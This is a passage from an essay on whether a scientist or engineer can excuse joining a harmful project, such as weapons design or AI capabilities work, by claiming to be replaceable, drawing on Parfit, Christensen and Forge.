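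Against this, Glover argues that such a person may be keeping his hands clean at other people's expense. In another of Williams's stories, soldiers are about to shoot twenty villagers, but will spare nineteen if a traveler called Jim shoots one himself. If Jim preserves his integrity by refusing, nineteen more people die. Glover also thinks that our admiration for people like Solzhenitsyn leads us to assume that what they do must be right. As for integrity, a person can reflect on a moral feeling and set it aside without losing his identity. For example, someone revolted by animal experiments may decide, after considering the medical value of the experiments, that his first reaction was excessive.

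Glover therefore accepts the excuse when the side effects are too small to matter. He adds that people should sometimes keep quiet about accepting it, because others would misuse it.

I find his reply much stronger for Jim than for most scientists. If Jim refuses, nineteen people die whom he could have saved. If an equally able and careful person would take a scientist's job, the scientist who refuses it to keep his hands clean harms only himself and his family. George's case is harder because a keener man would take the job if he refused. But George has only the word of the older chemist, who is trying to persuade him.

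### Outcomes that several people make certain

In his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit tried to explain how people can act wrongly without making a difference. In one example, two men shoot a third at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. Neither man made the victim's death more likely, but Parfit thought each had acted wrongly because together they killed him.

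He later changed his mind. Parfit (1988), in *What We Together Do*, a rough draft, argues that we can explain such cases by looking at each person separately:

- If the two men shot at the same moment by coincidence, each expected to kill the victim. Both are to blame, just as they would be for attempted murder.
- If they agreed beforehand to shoot, each made it likelier that the other would. Each man's agreement made a difference even though his shot did not.
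- If each was certain, without any agreement, that the other would shoot, neither made things worse. Whether we should blame them depends on why they shot.

The second case matters for anyone who recruits others to a dangerous project. A senior scientist who tells colleagues that he will join if they do can't excuse himself by saying the team would have managed without him, because he helped create the team. The same is true of a company's founders.

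Parfit also considers people who expect others to go ahead but aren't quite certain. If they lose nothing by refusing and there is the slightest chance that enough others will refuse, he thinks each person ought to refuse. Refusing a job usually does involve some loss, so the scientist has to weigh that loss against the chance that his own refusal stops the project. If the project would do 100,000 times as much harm as losing the job would do to him and his family, refusing is worthwhile when it has more than a 1 in 100,000 chance of stopping the project. Such a chance is plausible when a project depends on a few dozen specialists, but much less so when thousands of qualified people are applying.

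Sometimes nobody is replaceable, because everyone's act is necessary. *Reasons and Persons* also discusses such cases, and a blog post, *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* (2026), defends its conclusion. If two people together save two lives, and neither could have saved anyone alone, each should count both lives, not one. By the same reasoning, if two engineers are both essential to a weapon, neither can accept only half the blame, because either could have stopped it.

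### Profiting from harm that would happen anyway

Governments defend arms sales by saying that the buyer could get the weapons elsewhere. In 2014 the Hong Kong police fired British-made tear gas at peaceful protesters. Philip Hammond, the British foreign secretary, called the gas's origin "a rather immaterial point" because the police could have bought it from the United States. Defense One's *‘If We Don’t Sell Them Arms, Someone Else Will’ Is a Myth* (2023) reports that the Trump administration made a similar argument in 2019, after lawmakers voted to suspend arms transfers to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

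Christensen (2022), in *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm*, calls this the inconsequence argument. One problem is that an extra seller can drive down prices, which lets a brutal government buy more weapons. An extra scientist may similarly make it cheaper for a laboratory to expand.

A seller also can't rely on what he learns afterward. Christensen imagines a seller who has strong evidence that nobody else is offering the same weapons, sells them anyway, and then discovers that someone was. The sale made no difference, but the seller had good reason to think it would. If people are judged by the evidence they had at the time, the physicists who joined the atomic bomb project early can still defend their choice by pointing to their well-founded fear of a German bomb, even though Germany turned out not to be close to building one. A company that rushes out a dangerous product and only later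 learns that a competitor had one ready has a weaker defense than if it had known beforehand.

The most troubling example is a variation on Jim's story by the philosopher Victor Tadros. The soldier intends to kill only one villager, and offers Jim some jellybeans to do it for him. The villager dies either way, but it is surely wrong for Jim to kill him for sweets. Christensen notes that Jim means to kill, while many arms sellers only foresee that others will. Even so, Christensen thinks the sellers treat the victims' helplessness as a chance to make money. A funeral director also earns a living from other people's misfortune, but by relieving it.

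On this account of complicity, a person can share the guilt for harm that others do without making it worse. This bears directly on replaceability, because someone who claims only that another person would do the same work must have some other reason for doing it, such as money, ambition or curiosity. Curiosity was the most common reason Joseph Rotblat heard from colleagues who stayed at Los Alamos. George is less like Jim with his jellybeans, because George's children are suffering.

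Christensen only sketches this objection, and it won't persuade a strict consequentialist. It also doesn't apply to builders who sincerely want to keep a worse person from doing the work. They are trying to reduce the danger to victims, though many of them are also well paid.

### How replaceable people really are

Substitutes are rarely as quick, able and careful as the people they replace. Suppose, with invented figures, that a researcher would work at an AI company for two years. If she refuses, the company takes three months to find someone else, who gets 20% less done each month. Over the same two years, he does the equivalent of 16.8 months of her work. By joining, she adds the other 7.2 months, so she is only 70% replaceable.

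If the work is dangerous, those extra months count against joining. Even if she is more careful than he is, each month of her work has to be at least 30% less dangerous than the same amount of his to offset how much more she does, and the more talented she is, the larger that reduction has to be. If he is the more careful one, her greater output and her lesser care both count against her joining.

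The same arithmetic weakens the case for George. If his keener rival did 20% more each month but started three months later, the rival would do the equivalent of 25.2 months of George's work over the same two years, barely more than George's 24.

Filling a vacancy can also create another. If a company hires a substitute from a competitor, the competitor then has a job to fill, and so on, until someone enters the field who would otherwise have worked elsewhere. The whole industry loses the difference between what the person who refused would have contributed and what that last recruit contributes, which may be much larger than the difference between the person who refused and the first substitute.

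How replaceable a person is depends heavily on the job. A new graduate like George may be easy to replace, but a veteran weapons designer has skills that take years of practice to learn. Pay is a useful clue among AI researchers. OpenAI and DeepMind bid against each other for researchers in 2015, which employers don't usually do for people they can easily replace. A junior engineer with hundreds of equally good applicants behind him can much more plausibly claim to be replaceable, though he should still ask what else he could do with his time.

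A whole company is harder to replace than most of its staff. If it closed, rivals would get many of its customers, chips and researchers but would need time to absorb them. There would also be fewer teams racing. Its decision to close would be public, so Williams's doubt about whether anyone would follow George's example hardly applies.

Companies that say they are safer than their competitors are claiming that others would build the same capabilities without them and would take less care. This could be true. But a company good enough to do the best safety research on advanced models is probably also good at making them more advanced, so it faces the same problem as the talented researcher.

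### Weapons designers and conscientious insiders

Mikhail Kalashnikov designed the AK-47 rifle in 1946 to protect his country. Sixty years later he said it distressed him to see people use it to kill peaceful civilians. *No Consolation For Kalashnikov* (Forge, 2007) argues that any weapons designer risks the same regret. A design can last for centuries, long after the rifles made from it wear out, so someone who designs a weapon for a just war can't control who uses it in later wars.

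Forge argues that people who knowingly equip others to do harm also act wrongly, unless there is a good enough reason for that harm. This is his answer to designers, who often say that they harm nobody themselves. He also rejects the argument that some weapons are purely defensive, because an aggressor can use a missile shield to block retaliation. He advises young scientists to work on weapons only when their country faces an immediate threat of aggression. He suggests that they keep the patents and license them only until the threat has passed, and concedes that this may sound utopian.

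A replaceable designer could reply that his refusal wouldn't have stopped the design from being created. This reply is fair when several teams are close to the same design, as AI companies often are, but poor when an inventor is years ahead of everyone else. Forge's principle, as he states it, also doesn't depend on whether refusing would prevent the harm. His argument adds a reason for caution even when there is a real rival, because the weapon will still exist in five years, when the rival may be gone.

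A more ambitious reply is that a conscientious insider can do more good than someone who refuses. Insiders can make a weapon safer, warn the public, or argue over how their government uses it. The Manhattan Project offers little support for this. In June 1945 Leo Szilard and other scientists who had worked on the project wrote the Franck Report, which urged the government to demonstrate the bomb on an uninhabited island. The government ignored them. Rotblat, who had left the project by then, didn't stop the bomb either.

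British politicians have applied the insider's argument to a whole country, saying that selling arms to Saudi Arabia put Britain in a position to limit the unjust harm the Saudis did in their war in Yemen. *The Morality of Substitution Intervention* takes this argument seriously but finds that Britain has not plausibly used its influence to do enough good to offset the harm. The same test is fair for individuals, so an AI employee who has delayed a launch has a much better case than one who expects to become influential later.

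Insiders also change. They make friends, earn promotions and may come to own valuable shares, all of which make it easier to explain away each disappointment. Anyone who joins to do good from the inside should therefore decide beforehand what would make her resign, and tell someone outside the company who will remind her.
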